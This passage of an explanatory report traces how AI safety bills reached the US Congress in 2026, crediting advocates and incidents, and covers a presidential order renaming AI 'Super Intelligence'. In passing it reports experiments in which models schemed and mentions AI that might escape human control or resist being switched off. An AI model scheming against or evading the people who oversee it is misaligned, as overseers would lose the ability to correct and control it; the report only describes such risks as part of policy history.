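Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill just over six months before Anthropic announced Mythos and almost ten months before the Hugging Face breach, so neither event can explain its specialist terms. By 2025 researchers had published experiments in which models schemed, and advocates had spent two years explaining such dangers to congressional offices, which may help explain how the terms entered bills. Sherman openly credits Soares. The FRONTIER Act took many of its definitions from a California law, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had sponsored that law's predecessor.

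Incidents and stronger models better explain why so many members wanted a bill in 2026. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to the announcement of Mythos in April. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill directly to the breach. Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" when he explained the urgency of the SAFE AI Act.

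LaCasse relays a report that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in September largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. That month OpenAI also emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other groups sent the Senate's leaders a letter citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts (ARI, 2026). It concludes that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm signed it, but so did Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, none of which began on the forums. Few such groups would have signed a letter containing the word "existential" in 2023.

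The most likely explanation is that advocates supplied much of the vocabulary and some of the text, while stronger models and the breach gave members a reason to use them. Congress might have treated the breach as an ordinary hacking case and asked only about OpenAI's network security if advocates had not been involved, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill might have continued to receive little serious attention if the breach had not happened. The evidence for both claims is thin, because sponsors' announcements give the reasons members want voters to hear, and staffers who choose a bill's wording rarely explain where they found it.

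By mid-September, alarm about AI had not led to a vote in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three Senate bills, from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley, none of which had a timetable. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

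### "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI

On 29 September 2026, exactly a year after the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Stanciuc (2026) found that the order mentioned no other consultation.

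Agencies must use the new name in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The legal definition stays the same, so "Super Intelligence" covers everything the law already calls AI, including a program that sorts an agency's post. In *AI by any other name*, Dickey expected the order to create "a terminology challenge" for people who manage AI in organisations.

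The order creates a bigger problem for advocates, who use "superintelligence" for AI that nobody has built and that they think nobody should build yet. Six days before the order, Sanders had unveiled a bill to ban it permanently. As the administration uses the term, banning "Super Intelligence" would mean banning all AI, and a company that wanted to defeat the bill could encourage the confusion. Pollsters who ask whether the government should ban superintelligence will also have to explain which meaning they intend.

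The order may help advocates slightly, because an official who types "Super Intelligence" every day is unlikely to find the term outlandish. A 2023 EA Forum post had warned advocates that it sounded like science fiction to many people. But the official may also assume that it refers to the chatbot on the office computer. Advocates can avoid this confusion by describing what they fear, such as AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work and that nobody can switch off. The description is longer, but it would have been clearer to most staffers even before the order.

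Company leaders still use "superintelligence" in its older sense, to mean something that does not exist yet. In an appeal that Hashim and colleagues quoted in December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote "As we approach superintelligence", although by the administration's definition superintelligence has existed for decades.

Congress doesn't have to follow the order, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's own definitions would protect it from most of the confusion. The FRONTIER Act is more exposed because it borrows its definition of AI from an existing statute. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and consider whether it should replace that statute's definition of AI. If Congress adopted a broad definition and also passed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, federal law would use "Super Intelligence" for all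 AI and "artificial superintelligence" for the kind that might escape human control.
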